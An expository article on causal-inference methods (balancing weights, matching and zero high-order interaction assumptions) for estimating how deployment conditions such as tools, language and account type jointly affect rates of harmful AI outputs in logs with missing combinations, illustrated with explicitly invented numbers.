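# Estimating the joint effect of deployment conditions on AI failures from logs with missing combinations

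## The problem: several conditions, one log and an empty combination

Companies that offer AI systems to the public keep deployment logs, usually with one entry per conversation. An entry contains the text, the circumstances under which the system ran and, once a person or a grading model has judged the output, a label for whether it was harmful. A chatbot may run for a business customer or a private one, with or without tools such as web search, in English or in Swahili. Customer type, tool access and language are deployment conditions (factors, in statistics), and a combination is one setting of all the conditions. The operator wants to learn from the log how the conditions jointly change the rate of harmful outputs. Counting the harmful outputs in each combination is not enough, because some combinations never occur in the log. Nobody assigned conversations to the others at random either,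 so those groups differ in more than their conditions.

### What a log holds

Real logs have gaps even before anyone divides them up. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) studied about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They had another model grade the last reply in each conversation, and for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 they counted 110.2 replies with disallowed sexual content per 100,000, 63.4 with harassment and 4.6 with extremism. They left out Enterprise accounts, traffic through the programming interface (API), the coding product Codex and any conversation with an attached file. No statistical method could use that extract to compare Enterprise accounts with consumer ones.

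Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on two logs with different gaps. In Claude Code, its coding agent, Anthropic can follow a session from start to finish and see how experienced the user is. On its public API, which other companies build products on, it sees individual tool calls but cannot reliably join them into sessions or directly measure the user's experience. It had Claude score nearly a million of those calls for risk on a scale from 1 to 10. An analyst may therefore have a risk score for every call without knowing how experienced the user was or what the agent did next.

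### Why not one condition at a time

An operator could study the conditions one at a time, as researchers often do. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model receives the same prompts and policies with and without executable tools, on the single task of transferring funds. This isolates the effect of tools on that task, with all other conditions fixed. It doesn't show whether tools would do the same damage in another language.

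There is good reason to doubt that each condition has the same effect regardless of the others. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) gave ten models harmful requests that came with a web address, and recorded whether the model fetched the page and whether it then wrote something harmful. On average, the models fetched the page for 46.9% of requests in English and 67.4% across six other languages. Claude Haiku 4.5 fetched it for 21.3% of requests in English and 44.9% in Swahili, and when it did, the share of harmful answers rose from 44.4% in English to 64.7% in Swahili. Multiplying the two rates gives the share of harmful requests that led to a harmful answer after a fetch, which was roughly one in ten in English and three in ten in Swahili. A model without tools can't fetch the page, so a study of language in a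 product without tools would miss this part of the effect. These were all harmful requests in a controlled setting, so the percentages don't show how often ordinary traffic goes wrong. *AgentS4D* (2026), a benchmark, tested 20 pairings of a language model with a harness, the software that gives the model its tools and instructions, and similarly found that changing the harness changed how safely the same model behaved.

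Studying one condition at a time has another defect with logged data, which Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Universal Framework for Factorial Matched Observational Studies with General Treatment Types*. Suppose an analyst matches conversations with tools to similar conversations without them and treats language as a background characteristic. The comparison then gives the effect of tools in whatever language the conversation already had. It cannot give the effect of changing both tools and language, because language never varies within a matched pair. Yu and Ding (2024) add in *Balancing Weights for Causal Inference in Observational Factorial Studies* that the investigator has to repeat the whole exercise for each condition to estimate every effect with the same precision.

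### Eight combinations, one of them empty

Studying conditions jointly is difficult because the number of combinations grows quickly. If each of $k$ conditions takes two values, there are $2^k$ combinations, which is eight for three conditions, 32 for five and 1,024 for ten. A million conversations spread evenly over 1,024 combinations would leave fewer than a thousand in each, and at a failure rate of 10 per 10,000 an analyst could expect about one failure per combination. Real traffic is uneven, so some combinations are rare and others are empty, by chance or because the operator never offered them.

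The following example and its numbers are invented. It has three conditions (account type, tools and language), and its failure rates are harmful outputs per 10,000 conversations. The rates are adjusted for confounders, factors that influence both the combination a conversation falls under and whether it fails.

| Account | Tools off, English | Tools on, English | Tools off, Swahili | Tools on, Swahili |
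| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Business | 10 | 40 | 30 | 90 |
| Consumer | 20 | 60 | 45 | empty |

Williams and colleagues report rates for nine kinds of disallowed content in GPT-5.4 that add up to about 27 per 10,000 replies. A conversation can contain many replies, so rates in the tens per 10,000 conversations are plausible.

Some effects can be read directly from the log. Tools add 30 harmful outputs per 10,000 conversations for business accounts in English, 40 for consumers in English and 60 for business accounts in Swahili. Suppose the operator is considering giving Swahili-speaking consumers access to tools. That is the only combination with no conversations in the log.

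### What an effect is

To work out how the empty cell limits what we can estimate, we need a definition of an effect that does not depend on which combinations have data. *Causal inference from 2^k factorial designs using the potential outcomes model* (Dasgupta, Pillai and Rubin, 2012; journal version 2015) provides one. A potential outcome is the result a conversation would have had under a given combination, whether or not the conversation ran under that combination. In the example, every conversation has eight potential outcomes, and the log records one. Averaging the potential outcomes for one combination over all conversations gives the failure rate the system would have if every conversation ran under that combination.

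Textbooks tended to define effects as parameters of a regression model for the observed results. Dasgupta and colleagues objected that the purpose of the study should determine the quantity of interest. This matters for an empty combination because the failure rate for consumers using tools in Swahili is a definite number, even though the log contains no such conversations.

The main effect of a condition is the change in failure rate from switching that condition, averaged equally over all settings of the others. In symbols, for condition $j$,

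$$\tau_j = \frac{1}{2^{k-1}} \sum_{z} g_j(z)\,\bar{Y}(z)$$

where $z$ runs over the $2^k$ combinations, $\bar{Y}(z)$ is the average potential outcome under $z$, and $g_j(z)$ is $+1$ for combinations where condition $j$ takes its second value (tools on, say) and $-1$ where it takes its first. With three conditions this is just the average of four rates minus the average of the other four. Write $x$ for the unknown rate, and the main effect of tools is

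$$\frac{40+60+90+x}{4} - \frac{10+20+30+45}{4} = \frac{85+x}{4}.$$

If $x$ were 90, tools would add about 44 harmful outputs per 10,000 conversations. If it were 200, they would add about 71. The main effects of a consumer account, $(x-45)/4$, and of Swahili, $(35+x)/4$, also depend on $x$, so one empty combination out of eight leaves all three main effects undetermined.

Equal averaging gives the Swahili combinations half the weight even if they make up only 2% of traffic, so an operator who cares about the total number of failures might reasonably want a different average.

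An interaction is the extent to which the effect of one condition depends on another. Among business accounts, tools add 30 in English and 60 in Swahili. By convention, the interaction is half the difference, so the interaction between tools and language for those accounts is 15. Multiplying the sign patterns for the main effects entry by entry gives the sign pattern for their interaction. (The two-condition example in the 2012 preprint misprints this pattern, which should be $+1, -1, -1, +1$.) The order of an interaction is the number of conditions involved. Three conditions have three main effects, three interactions of order two and one of order three. With the overall average, that makes eight unknowns, but the log supplies only seven rates, and more traffic of the same kind would make those rates more precise without supplying the missing one.

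Dasgupta and colleagues also need two assumptions for potential outcomes to be well defined. One conversation's result must not depend on which combinations other conversations ran under, and each combination must have no hidden versions. The second assumption is hard to meet for language, because a request typed by a native speaker and a machine translation of an English request both count as "Swahili", and a model may well treat them differently.

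### Why raw rates mislead

Even the seven filled cells could not be read directly from a log. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a router that sends harder queries to a larger model, which can make the larger model look worse in the raw log. Anthropic's figures suggest that the same problem could easily arise with human involvement. On its public API, some form of human involvement accompanied 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on high-complexity ones, so a comparison of supervised and unsupervised agents there would also compare easier tasks with harder ones.

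This example for tools also uses invented counts. Suppose that in English business conversations, users turn to tools more often for risky requests, such as questions about breaking into computer systems.

| Group | Kind of request | Conversations | Harmful outputs | Rate per 10,000 | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tools off | Ordinary | 90,000 | 36 | 4 | 0.78 |
| Tools off | Risky | 10,000 | 24 | 24 | 3 |
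| Tools on | Ordinary | 50,000 | 80 | 16 | 1.4 |
| Tools on | Risky | 50,000 | 480 | 96 | 0.6 |

Within each kind of request, tools multiply the rate of harmful outputs by exactly four. The raw ratio is more than nine, with 560 harmful outputs in 100,000 conversations with tools and 60 in 100,000 without. It is higher because half the requests with tools are risky, compared with a tenth of those without.

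Reweighting corrects this. Suppose risky requests make up 30% of the whole log, the same share as in these 200,000 conversations. Each conversation gets a weight equal to the share of its kind of request in the whole log, divided by the share in its own group. A risky request without tools counts three times (0.3 divided by 0.1), and a risky request with tools counts 0.6 times (0.3 divided by 0.5). The weighted number of harmful outputs is then 28 + 72 = 100 without tools and 112 + 288 = 400 with tools. Each group still has a total weight of 100,000, so the rates are 10 and 40 per 10,000, as in the first table. Yu and Ding start from the same ratio but use a set of measured features instead of one, then choose balancing weights that make the groups match on those features.

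The correction worked because the log recorded which requests were risky. Without that record, the analyst would have had only the figures 6 and 56, and no sign that anything was wrong. The method also needs positivity, which means that every kind of conversation has some chance of occurring under every combination compared. If no risky requests had run without tools, the weight for that group would have been 0.3 divided by zero. An empty combination is the extreme case because it has no conversations of any kind to reweight.

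### Four answers to the empty combination

Statisticians developed these weighting estimators for other subjects. Yu and Ding applied theirs to four chemical exposures and the heart rates of 2,003 American women, and *Propensity score weighted Cox regression for survival outcomes in observational studies* (2026) extends weighting for several treatments to studies of how long patients go before some event. Some work on AI logs addresses similar problems. *Causal LLM Routing* (2025) corrects for how past systems chose which model would answer a query, but this involves a single choice rather than several conditions at once. *Identifying Model Quality Effects on User Engagement* (2026) uses observational data on an AI product, but its outcome is engagement rather than harm. A search found no published studies that apply factorial weighting estimators to AI deployment logs, so the application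 is a proposal to be tested.

There are four ways to handle the missing rate. Yu and Ding assume that interactions above some chosen order are zero, which in the example would let an analyst solve for $x$ from the seven known rates. A more cautious analyst estimates only the effects that the available combinations can support, an approach similar to that of Pashley and Bind's *Causal Inference for Multiple Treatments using Fractional Factorial Designs* (2019), which deals with experiments that run only a chosen fraction of the combinations. A third option is to keep the full question but assume a different structure, for instance that failure rates across many groups of users follow a few common patterns. Finally, the operator can run the missing combination, in an experiment or by replaying stored conversations. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (2026) gives this option some support, because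 in its setting experimental outcomes and simulated outputs are enough to identify the target, and the log only makes the estimate more precise.

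## Weighting a log so that it resembles a factorial experiment

Before dealing with an empty combination, an analyst needs a method that works when every combination occurs. Suppose for now that some Swahili-speaking consumers did have tools, so the log covers all eight combinations.

In a factorial experiment, the operator would assign conversations to the eight combinations at random and in equal numbers. Every combination would then contain the same mix of requests, and each condition would be spread evenly over the settings of the others. The operator could estimate every main effect and interaction by comparing plain averages. A log has neither the same mix of requests in every combination nor the even spread of conditions, so Yu and Ding (posted October 2023, revised November 2024) look for weights that produce both.

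### Treating each combination as a separate treatment

The simplest approach ignores the fact that combinations are built from conditions. It treats the eight combinations as eight unrelated treatments, and weights each conversation by the inverse of the probability that a conversation with its features would run under its combination. If $\pi_z(X)$ is that probability for combination $z$ and features $X$, the estimated failure rate is

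$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i:\,Z_i=z}\frac{Y_i}{\pi_z(X_i)}$$

where $N$ is the number of conversations in the log, $Z_i$ is the combination under which conversation $i$ ran, and $Y_i$ is 1 for a harmful output and 0 otherwise. A conversation that had a one in ten chance of running under its combination counts ten times, to make up for nine similar conversations that ran under others.

Analysts have to estimate these probabilities, often with multinomial logistic regression, a model that predicts which of several categories an item belongs to. If the model has the wrong form, the weights will be wrong. Small probabilities also produce very large weights. In a log of a million conversations, one harmful output with a probability of one in 10,000 would add 100 per 10,000 to the estimated failure rate of its combination, which is more than any rate in the invented table.

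*Propensity score weighted Cox regression for survival outcomes in observational studies* reports data on 94,313 patients taking one of three weight-loss drugs. One patient had an estimated probability of one in ten million of receiving the drug they actually took. With everyone included, the hazard ratio for heart failure events between two of the drugs was 54.82. Removing the 9.9% of patients with probabilities below 0.05 lowered it to 1.47. The paper also reports simulations of 1,000 people each, with two treatments and so four combinations. As the groups became less alike, the bias in one effect rose from 4% to 36%, and the share of 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value fell from 95% to 65%.

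This problem worsens as the number of combinations grows. Kramer, Kennedy and Opper (2026), in *Causal Inference with High-Dimensional Treatments*, showed that without assumptions about how treatments relate to one another, the worst-case error is at least roughly the number of treatments divided by the number of observations. Each treatment gets only a fraction of the data, and most treatment probabilities must be close to zero. They contrast this with treatments made up of several yes-or-no components, where every observation can provide information about every component. Their basic model of such treatments has no interactions, but an analyst can add them as extra components.

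An analyst can also choose the weights directly, without first estimating probabilities, so that each feature has the same weighted average in every combination as in the whole log. This removes the risk of a wrong probability model. But Yu and Ding note that matching $S$ features exactly requires at least $S$ conversations in every combination. They ask whether fewer requirements would suffice if only the main effects and low-order interactions matter.

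### Why balancing the requests is not enough

To see what the weights have to achieve, Yu and Ding start with a simple model of the outcome. Code each condition as $-1$ or $+1$, and let $h_1,\dots,h_S$ be the features that the analyst chooses to balance, such as the length of a request or its risk score. The model is

$$E[Y_i(z)\mid X_i]=\sum_{s=1}^{S}\alpha_s h_s(X_i)+\sum_{J}\beta_J\prod_{j\in J}z_j$$

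where $J$ runs over all sets of conditions up to the highest order of interaction that the analyst keeps. The expected failure rate is therefore a part that depends on the request plus a part that depends on the conditions. The coefficients $\alpha_s$ and $\beta_J$ are unknown.

Take the main effect of tools. Let $A_i$ be 1 if conversation $i$ had tools and 0 if it did not. The weighted estimate of the average failure rate with tools is $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i w_iA_iY_i$. Putting the model into this expression and subtracting the true value leaves a bias of

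$$\sum_{s}\alpha_s\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_i w_iA_ih_s(X_i)-\frac{1}{N}\sum_i h_s(X_i)\right]+\sum_{J}\beta_J\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_i w_iA_i\prod_{j\in J}Z_{ij}-\frac{1}{2^{k-1}}\sum_{z:\,\text{tools on}}\ \prod_{j\in J}z_j\right]$$

where $Z_{ij}$ is the setting of condition $j$ in conversation $i$. Since nobody knows the coefficients, the safe course is to choose weights that make every bracket zero.

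The brackets with $\alpha_s$ give the usual requirement from studies of a single treatment, that the weighted average of each feature among conversations with tools must equal its average in the whole log. The brackets with $\beta_J$ concern the other conditions. Among conversations with tools, half the weight must be on Swahili and half on English, and half must be on business accounts and half on consumer accounts. Language and account type must also be uncorrelated after weighting.

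The rates for business accounts show the error from leaving this out. Suppose the requests are equally risky everywhere and need no correction, but 90% of the conversations with tools are in Swahili and only 10% of those without. The average rate is then 85 per 10,000 with tools (a tenth of 40 plus nine tenths of 90) and 12 without, a difference of 73. The true effect of tools is 30 in English and 60 in Swahili, which averages 45. The other 28 comes from the uneven mix of languages. To remove it, the analyst would count each English conversation with tools five times and each Swahili one about 0.56 times, and swap these weights for conversations without tools.

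With only one condition, the extra requirement just makes the weights add up to the right total. That's why it doesn't come up separately in the literature on single treatments.

### When tools matter more for some requests than others

The simple model has an obvious weakness, which is that tools must raise the failure rate by the same amount for every request. In the invented example with risky requests, tools multiply the rate by four, which adds 12 failures per 10,000 for ordinary requests and 72 for risky ones. Yu and Ding therefore let the coefficient on each feature depend on the conditions. The weights must then satisfy

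$$\sum_i w_iA_i\,h_s(X_i)\prod_{j\in J}Z_{ij}=\frac{1}{2^{k-1}}\sum_{z:\,\text{tools on}}\ \prod_{j\in J}z_j\ \sum_i h_s(X_i)$$

for every feature $s$ and every set $J$, with a matching equation for conversations without tools. The difference is easiest to see in a bad set of weights. Suppose that among conversations with tools, 30% of the weight is on risky requests, as in the whole log, and half is on Swahili, but all the risky requests are in English. These weights meet the requirements of the simple model for risk and language. They fail the new ones, which also require risky requests to make up 30% of the weight within each language.

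Three conditions with pairwise interactions give six sets $J$ (three single conditions and three pairs). With 20 features and two sides (with and without tools), the main effect of tools requires 240 constraints, compared with 52 in the simple model. The analyst wants to estimate six effects with the same weights, so the total is 1,440 constraints.

But most of these constraints are duplicates. Among conversations with tools, for example, multiplying by the tools setting changes nothing, so the constraint for tools and language together is the same as the one for language alone. Only 160 distinct constraints remain, 20 for each of the eight combinations. Together they require every feature to have the right average in every combination, which is the same requirement as in balancing each combination separately.

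Each constraint multiplies the pattern of one effect by the pattern of another, so keeping interactions between two conditions means balancing products of up to four conditions. The factorial method therefore saves no constraints when there are only three or four conditions. With ten conditions, it needs 386 constraints per feature instead of 1,024, but 20 features still require 7,720 constraints.

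For the operator with three conditions, the weights balance every combination, so the estimates don't depend on the three-way interaction being zero, although Yu and Ding assume it is. That assumption matters when there are more conditions or when a combination is empty.

### Choosing the weights

Many sets of weights may satisfy the constraints. Yu and Ding take the one that solves

$$\min_{w_i\ge 0}\ \sum_{i=1}^{N}w_i^2\quad\text{subject to all the balance constraints.}$$

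If every outcome is equally noisy, the variance of a weighted average is proportional to the sum of the squared weights, so minimizing that sum gives the most precise estimate. Other measures of the weights' spread would also work. Yu and Ding rule out negative weights because they extrapolate beyond the data and because a conversation with a weight of minus three is hard to interpret.

Ruling out negative weights can make the problem unsolvable. If every Swahili conversation with tools opened with a request longer than the log's average, no non-negative weights could bring the average length down to match. Yu and Ding offer a proof that a solution exists with high probability in large samples, but they show only that the constraints are linearly independent, which doesn't guarantee a solution unless weights can be negative. For a rare combination, an operator may well have to drop some features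 or accept approximate balance.

A log of a million conversations has a million weights, which would be slow to find directly. The usual way around this is the dual problem, an equivalent problem with one unknown, called a multiplier, for each constraint. Let $B_i$ be the list of terms that multiply $w_i$ in the constraints, $b_i$ conversation $i$'s contribution to the targets, and $\lambda$ the list of multipliers. The analyst maximises

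$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left\{-\tfrac14(\lambda^{\mathsf T}B_i)^2\,\mathbf 1(\lambda^{\mathsf T}B_i<0)-\lambda^{\mathsf T}b_i\right\}$$

over $\lambda$, and the weights follow as $w_i=\max(0,\,-\lambda^{\mathsf T}B_i/2)$. Each weight is a linear score based on the conversation's features and conditions, cut off at zero. The three-condition example has 160 unknowns however long the log is, and standard methods such as Newton's can find them quickly.

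If the only thing to balance is whether a request is risky, the solution gives the same weights as the invented example (0.78, 3, 1.4 and 0.6), except that they are rescaled so that every combination counts equally.

None of these calculations use the outcomes, so an operator can fix the weights before anyone grades a conversation for harm. This avoids the temptation to adjust the weights until the results look right.

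### How precise the estimates are

Yu and Ding prove that in large samples the error of an estimated effect $\hat\tau$ follows a normal distribution:

$$\sqrt N(\hat\tau-\tau)\to\mathcal N(0,\ \sigma_\tau^2+\sigma_\varepsilon^2),\qquad \sigma_\tau^2=\mathrm{Var}\left(\frac{1}{2^{k-1}}\sum_z g(z)\,E[Y(z)\mid X]\right)$$

Here $g(z)$ is the pattern of plus and minus signs that defines the effect. The first part, $\sigma_\tau^2$, measures how much the effect varies between conversations with different features. It matters because the log is only a sample of possible traffic. The second, $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$, is the remaining noise in the outcomes, magnified by uneven weights. (The printed theorem scales the first part by $1/2^k$, but a lemma in the supplement implies $1/2^{2k-2}$, as in the formula above.)

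In the 200,000 invented English business conversations, the effect of tools is 12 per 10,000 for ordinary requests and 72 per 10,000 for risky ones. This difference between request types contributes a standard error of 0.06 per 10,000. Noise in the outcomes contributes about 2.4, so the estimated effect of 30 would have a 95% interval of roughly 25 to 35. Risky requests without tools make up 5% of the conversations but account for 38% of the variance, because each one has a weight of three.

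In practice the variance has to be estimated from the data. Yu and Ding's estimator treats the multipliers and the effect as the joint solution of one system of equations. It calculates how far each conversation moves the estimate, both directly and by changing the weights, and averages the squares. They prove that this converges to the true variance. The analyst has to remove duplicate constraints first, because they would make a matrix in the calculation impossible to invert. The same approach gives covariances between effects, and it is safer than the paper's formula for several effects at once, which drops the plus and minus signs from the noise.

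### What has to be true

The method rests on four main assumptions. The first is no unmeasured confounding, which means that among conversations with the same features, the combination is unrelated to the potential outcomes. AI logs may well violate this assumption. The second is that positivity holds for every combination. The third is that interactions above the chosen order are negligible. The fourth is that the expected outcome is a linear function of the chosen features within each combination.

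The last assumption is more demanding for some features than for others. If the only feature is whether a request is risky, any pattern of failure rates satisfies it. If the feature is a risk score from 1 to 10, entered as a single number, the assumption requires the failure rate to rise by the same amount with each one-point increase in the score. The analyst can instead enter a separate indicator for each level above the first, but this takes nine features instead of one and so 72 constraints instead of eight.

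The theorems also require the noise in the outcomes to be independent of the features and the conditions. A log of harmful outputs can't meet this requirement, because the noise in a yes-or-no outcome depends on the failure rate. The noise variance is about 24 times larger at a rate of 96 per 10,000 than at 4 per 10,000. The variance estimator may still work, since it uses each conversation's own contribution, but the proofs as written don't cover this case. They also assume that conversations are independent of one another, which is doubtful if a few heavy users supply many of them.

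### Simulations

Yu and Ding tested the method on artificial data with three conditions and five features, repeating each test 1,000 times, mostly with 1,000 units. They used three outcome models. In one, the effects of conditions and features added up. In another, the effect of each condition varied with the features. The third included sines, cosines and a cut-off, which the chosen features could not represent exactly. They compared two versions of their weighting, one using the simpler set of constraints and the other the fuller set, with two regressions, one of which included products of features and conditions.

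When the effects were additive, all four methods did about equally well, with the regressions slightly more accurate. Under the other two models, weighting with the fuller constraints had the smallest error. A test with five conditions and all their pairwise interactions gave a similar result.

I would not read too much into the win over regression, some would say, and there is a specific reason for caution.

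Yu and Ding describe the regression estimate as twice the coefficient on each condition. When the regression includes products of the conditions and features that have not been centred on their averages, this estimate gives the effect for a unit whose features are all zero. That effect is 0 in the second outcome model, while the true average effect is about 0.6. Centring the features would fix this, and a correctly specified regression should then do at least as well as weighting.

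With the third outcome model, a poor choice of features biased the estimate for one condition. In a version with mildly unequal noise, the bias was 0.06, against a true effect of about 0.2, and the 95% intervals contained the true value 91% of the time. The bias for the other two conditions was close to zero. All the simulated outcomes were continuous, so none of these tests resembles a log in which a few conversations in a thousand fail.

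### Four chemicals and heart rate

Yu and Ding studied volatile chemicals and heart rate in 2,003 women aged 15 to 49 from a US national health survey of 2003 to 2012. They counted each chemical as present if its blood concentration exceeded the detection limit, which gave 16 combinations. The smallest contained 15 women and the largest 386. The groups differed a great deal, with 75% of the women smoking in one combination and 1% in another. The weights balanced age, race, income relative to the poverty line, hypertension, alcohol and smoking.

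| Chemical | Weighting (95% interval) | Regression (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Benzene | −0.29 (−1.86 to 1.28) | 2.18 (−4.17 to 8.53) |
| 1,4-Dichlorobenzene | 1.72 (0.13 to 3.30) | −1.77 (−6.71 to 3.17) |
| Ethylbenzene | −0.29 (−1.87 to 1.28) | −1.72 (−8.09 to 4.65) |
| MTBE (a petrol additive) | 2.06 (0.47 to 3.65) | 0.85 (−4.20 to 5.91) |

In the weighted analysis, two of the chemicals raised heart rate, while regression detected no effects. The regression intervals are three to four times as wide as the weighted ones. Uncentred features could also explain the difference, because the regression coefficients would then estimate effects for a woman aged zero.

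None of the six pairwise interactions was statistically significant, and Yu and Ding conclude that this supports earlier studies that examined one chemical at a time. That conclusion seems too strong, because two of the interactions were estimated at about −1.56, nearly as large as the main effects, and their intervals only just included zero (−3.14 to 0.02 and −3.13 to 0.02). The data are compatible with either no interaction or a substantial one.

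### From blood samples to conversations

Each part of the health study has a counterpart in a deployment log.

| Ingredient | Health study | Deployment log |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unit | A woman | A conversation |
| Conditions | Four chemicals, detected or not | Account type, tools, language |
| Features to balance | Age, race, income, hypertension, alcohol, smoking | Topic, risk and length of the opening request, time of day, age of the account |
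| Outcome | Heart rate | Harmful output or not |

The features should describe the conversation before the conditions could affect it. A risk score, for example, should be based on the opening request rather than the whole conversation. Access to tools may change what users ask for later, and balancing on a whole-conversation score would then remove part of the effect that the operator wants to measure.

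The outcome also has to be known for every conversation. *Propensity score weighted Cox regression for survival outcomes in observational studies* points out that Yu and Ding's linear model does not suit outcomes such as the time until an event, when observation sometimes stops before the event. An operator who measured how long an agent runs before its first harmful action would have this problem, because many sessions end without one.

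Language usually has more than two values. Yu and Ding explain that their method extends to this case, with one group of conversations per value rather than just two groups. With seven languages, two account types and tools on or off, there are 28 combinations, and balancing 20 features in each takes 560 constraints. The operator also has to define "the effect of language", for instance as the difference between each language and English. Merging the other six languages into "not English" would reduce the number of constraints, but the result would depend on which of those languages were common in the log.

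### Matching as an alternative

Zhu and colleagues reach a similar goal by matching. For two conditions, their algorithm first pairs units that have similar features but differ as much as possible on one condition. It then joins pairs into sets of four that also differ on the other condition. In a log, one set might contain four similar requests, one for each combination of language (English or Swahili) and tool access (with or without). If there is no unmeasured confounding, the analyst can treat the 24 ways of assigning the four combinations within a set as equally likely, and base tests and confidence intervals on that.

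This method needs no model of how features affect the outcome. It also handles conditions that vary by degree, such as the number of tools available, without splitting them into high and low at an arbitrary threshold. Zhu and colleagues applied it to US counties during the COVID-19 pandemic, with reductions in work trips and in other trips as the two conditions, and formed 774 sets of four. In one of the comparisons, about half the features differed noticeably between the groups before matching, and none did afterwards. The researchers have not yet analysed any outcomes, so the precision of the estimates is still unknown.

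When failures are rare, the main drawback of matching is how much data it can discard. The algorithm uses each unit only once, so the smallest combination limits the number of complete sets. With three conditions, a complete set has eight conversations. If the rarest combination had 500 conversations, the complete sets would contain at most 4,000, and at the rates in the invented table only about 17 would be failures. Weighting can draw on the whole log. If a combination is empty, matching produces no complete sets, but Yu and Ding can adapt their weighting constraints to the remaining combinations by assuming that high-order interactions are zero.

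## The case for assuming that high-order interactions are zero

The log actually has no Swahili-speaking consumers with tools, so it gives only seven of the eight failure rates. Yu and Ding fill the gap by assuming that interactions above a chosen order are zero, which in the example means only the interaction between all three conditions. This assumption gives the analyst an equation for the missing rate, so the operator can still ask how tools change the failure rate across all accounts and both languages. The operator can also estimate the failure rate for the combination it is thinking of launching without exposing any users to it.

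### Why statisticians expect high-order interactions to be small

The effect hierarchy principle is that main effects tend to matter more than interactions between two conditions, which tend to matter more than interactions among three or more. The effect sparsity principle is that only a few effects are large. Both principles come from agricultural and industrial experiments, where trying every combination would cost too much. Yu and Ding think the principles apply in many other fields, but advise investigators to check them against knowledge of the subject.

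A Japanese welding experiment shows how much the principles can reduce the number of runs. *Some New Ideas in the Analysis of Screening Designs* (Box and Meyer, 1985) describes how Japan's national railway studied nine factors, each with two settings, in 16 runs instead of the 512 needed to test every combination. The designers expected four of the 36 possible pairwise interactions and assumed that the other 32 were negligible. Only two factors turned out to have a clear effect on the average strength of the weld. Box and Meyer were nevertheless uneasy about choosing interactions in advance, arguing that an investigator who needs an experiment to find the main effects can hardly be expected to guess which interactions matter.

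There is also a theoretical reason to expect small interactions. *The 2k-p Fractional Factorial Designs Part I* (Box and Hunter, 1961) points out that the outcome usually varies smoothly with a continuous variable, such as temperature. *A fresh look at effect aliasing and interactions* (Wu, 2017) compares a main effect to a first derivative and a pairwise interaction to a second derivative. An interaction between three variables would then be like a third derivative. If the outcome is smooth and the settings are close together, each of these effects is usually smaller than the one before.

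The smoothness argument doesn't apply to tools or language, because neither changes in small steps. For such variables, Box and Hunter rely on similarity. Experimenters put two solvents in the same factorial design because they expect the solvents to behave alike in at least some respects. The equivalent assumption for an AI system is that it fails in broadly similar ways with and without tools, and in English and Swahili. This is much less obvious, because language affects whether models fetch a harmful page at all.

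Box and Hunter give a worked example with four variables. The experimenter first runs eight of the 16 combinations, then the other eight. If all interactions between three or more variables are assumed to be zero, the first eight runs give main effects of 5.4, −0.4, 7.6 and 0.8. All 16 give 5.6, −0.3, 7.7 and 0.9, so the assumption introduced little error. But the first eight runs can't separate the pairwise interaction between variables 1 and 2 from the one between variables 3 and 4. They give only the sum of the two, which is −1.6. The full set gives −0.4 for variables 1 and 2 and −1.2 for variables 3 and 4. An analyst who attributed the whole −1.6 to variables 1 and 2 would have overstated their interaction fourfold.

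Assuming that too many interactions are zero can also produce a false main effect. Wu describes an experiment on the lifetime of metal castings, with seven factors and 12 runs. The original analysis considered only main effects and selected two factors. One was heat treatment, whose effect had the wrong sign. A later analysis that allowed pairwise interactions kept the other factor and replaced heat treatment with an interaction. Together, these two terms explained 90% of the variation, compared with 45% for the remaining factor alone.

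The general evidence favours hierarchy, at least in physical experiments. Li's MIT thesis, *System regularities in design of experiments and their applications*, analysed 113 data sets from published factorial experiments to measure such regularities. *Automated Analysis of Experiments using Hierarchical Garrote* (2024) cites two meta-analyses in support of the principles, and the review *Design of Experiments for Screening* (2015) finds substantial evidence for hierarchy.

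A further principle, effect heredity, has weaker support. Its strong version allows an interaction between two conditions only if both have main effects. *STAR* (2017) traces the idea to work by Frank Yates in 1937, and statisticians still use it. *Deep Adaptive Bayesian Screening* (2026), for example, builds it into a method for choosing experiments but calls it a modelling assumption. *Design of Experiments for Screening* reports evidence that heredity can fail, particularly in industrial experiments. The principle gives the operator no reason to rule out an interaction between the three conditions here, because all three appear to matter.

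### Filling in the missing rate

The calculation is easiest to follow in a table of how much tools add to the failure rate, in harmful outputs per 10,000 conversations.

| Account | English | Swahili |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Business | 30 | 60 |
| Consumer | 40 | $x-45$ |

For business accounts, tools add 30 more in Swahili than in English. If there is no three-way interaction, the same must be true for consumers, so tools add 70 for consumers in Swahili. Without tools their failure rate is 45, so with tools it would be 115. Written in terms of the seven known rates, this is

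$$x = 60+45+90+10-20-40-30 = 115.$$

The main effect of tools is the average of 30, 40, 60 and 70, which is 50. An analyst can get the same answer without calculating $x$, because 30 and 70 have the same sum as 40 and 60:

$$\frac{(60-20)+(90-30)}{2}=50.$$

This is the average of two contrasts in the log, one for consumers in English and one for businesses in Swahili. The other three combinations do not affect it. The same method gives a main effect of 17.5 for a consumer account and 37.5 for Swahili. The rate for business accounts in English without tools cancels out of all three main effects, even if that combination makes up most of the traffic, but it still affects the interactions and the overall mean.

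The assumption is a single statement about a single number, which makes it easy to see what happens if it is wrong. If the three-way interaction is $\delta$ instead of zero, then

$$x=115+4\delta,\qquad \tau_{\text{tools}}=50+\delta.$$

For instance, a true rate of 200 for Swahili-speaking consumers with tools would mean a three-way interaction of about 21. An operator who can use knowledge of the product to limit $\delta$ can turn that limit into a range for the rate.

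### The general solution

With more conditions, or more empty combinations, the calculation needs matrices. Let $G$ be a table of plus and minus ones with a row for every combination and a column for every effect, plus a column of ones for the overall mean. Yu and Ding sort the rows into observed combinations ($o$) and unobserved ones ($u$), and the columns into effects they keep ($+$) and effects they set to zero ($-$). The block $G_{u-}$, for instance, contains the signs of the zero effects in the empty combinations. Write $\bar Y_o$ and $\bar Y_u$ for the lists of known and missing average outcomes. Setting the high-order interactions to zero gives

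$$0=G_{o-}^{\mathsf T}\bar Y_o+G_{u-}^{\mathsf T}\bar Y_u.$$

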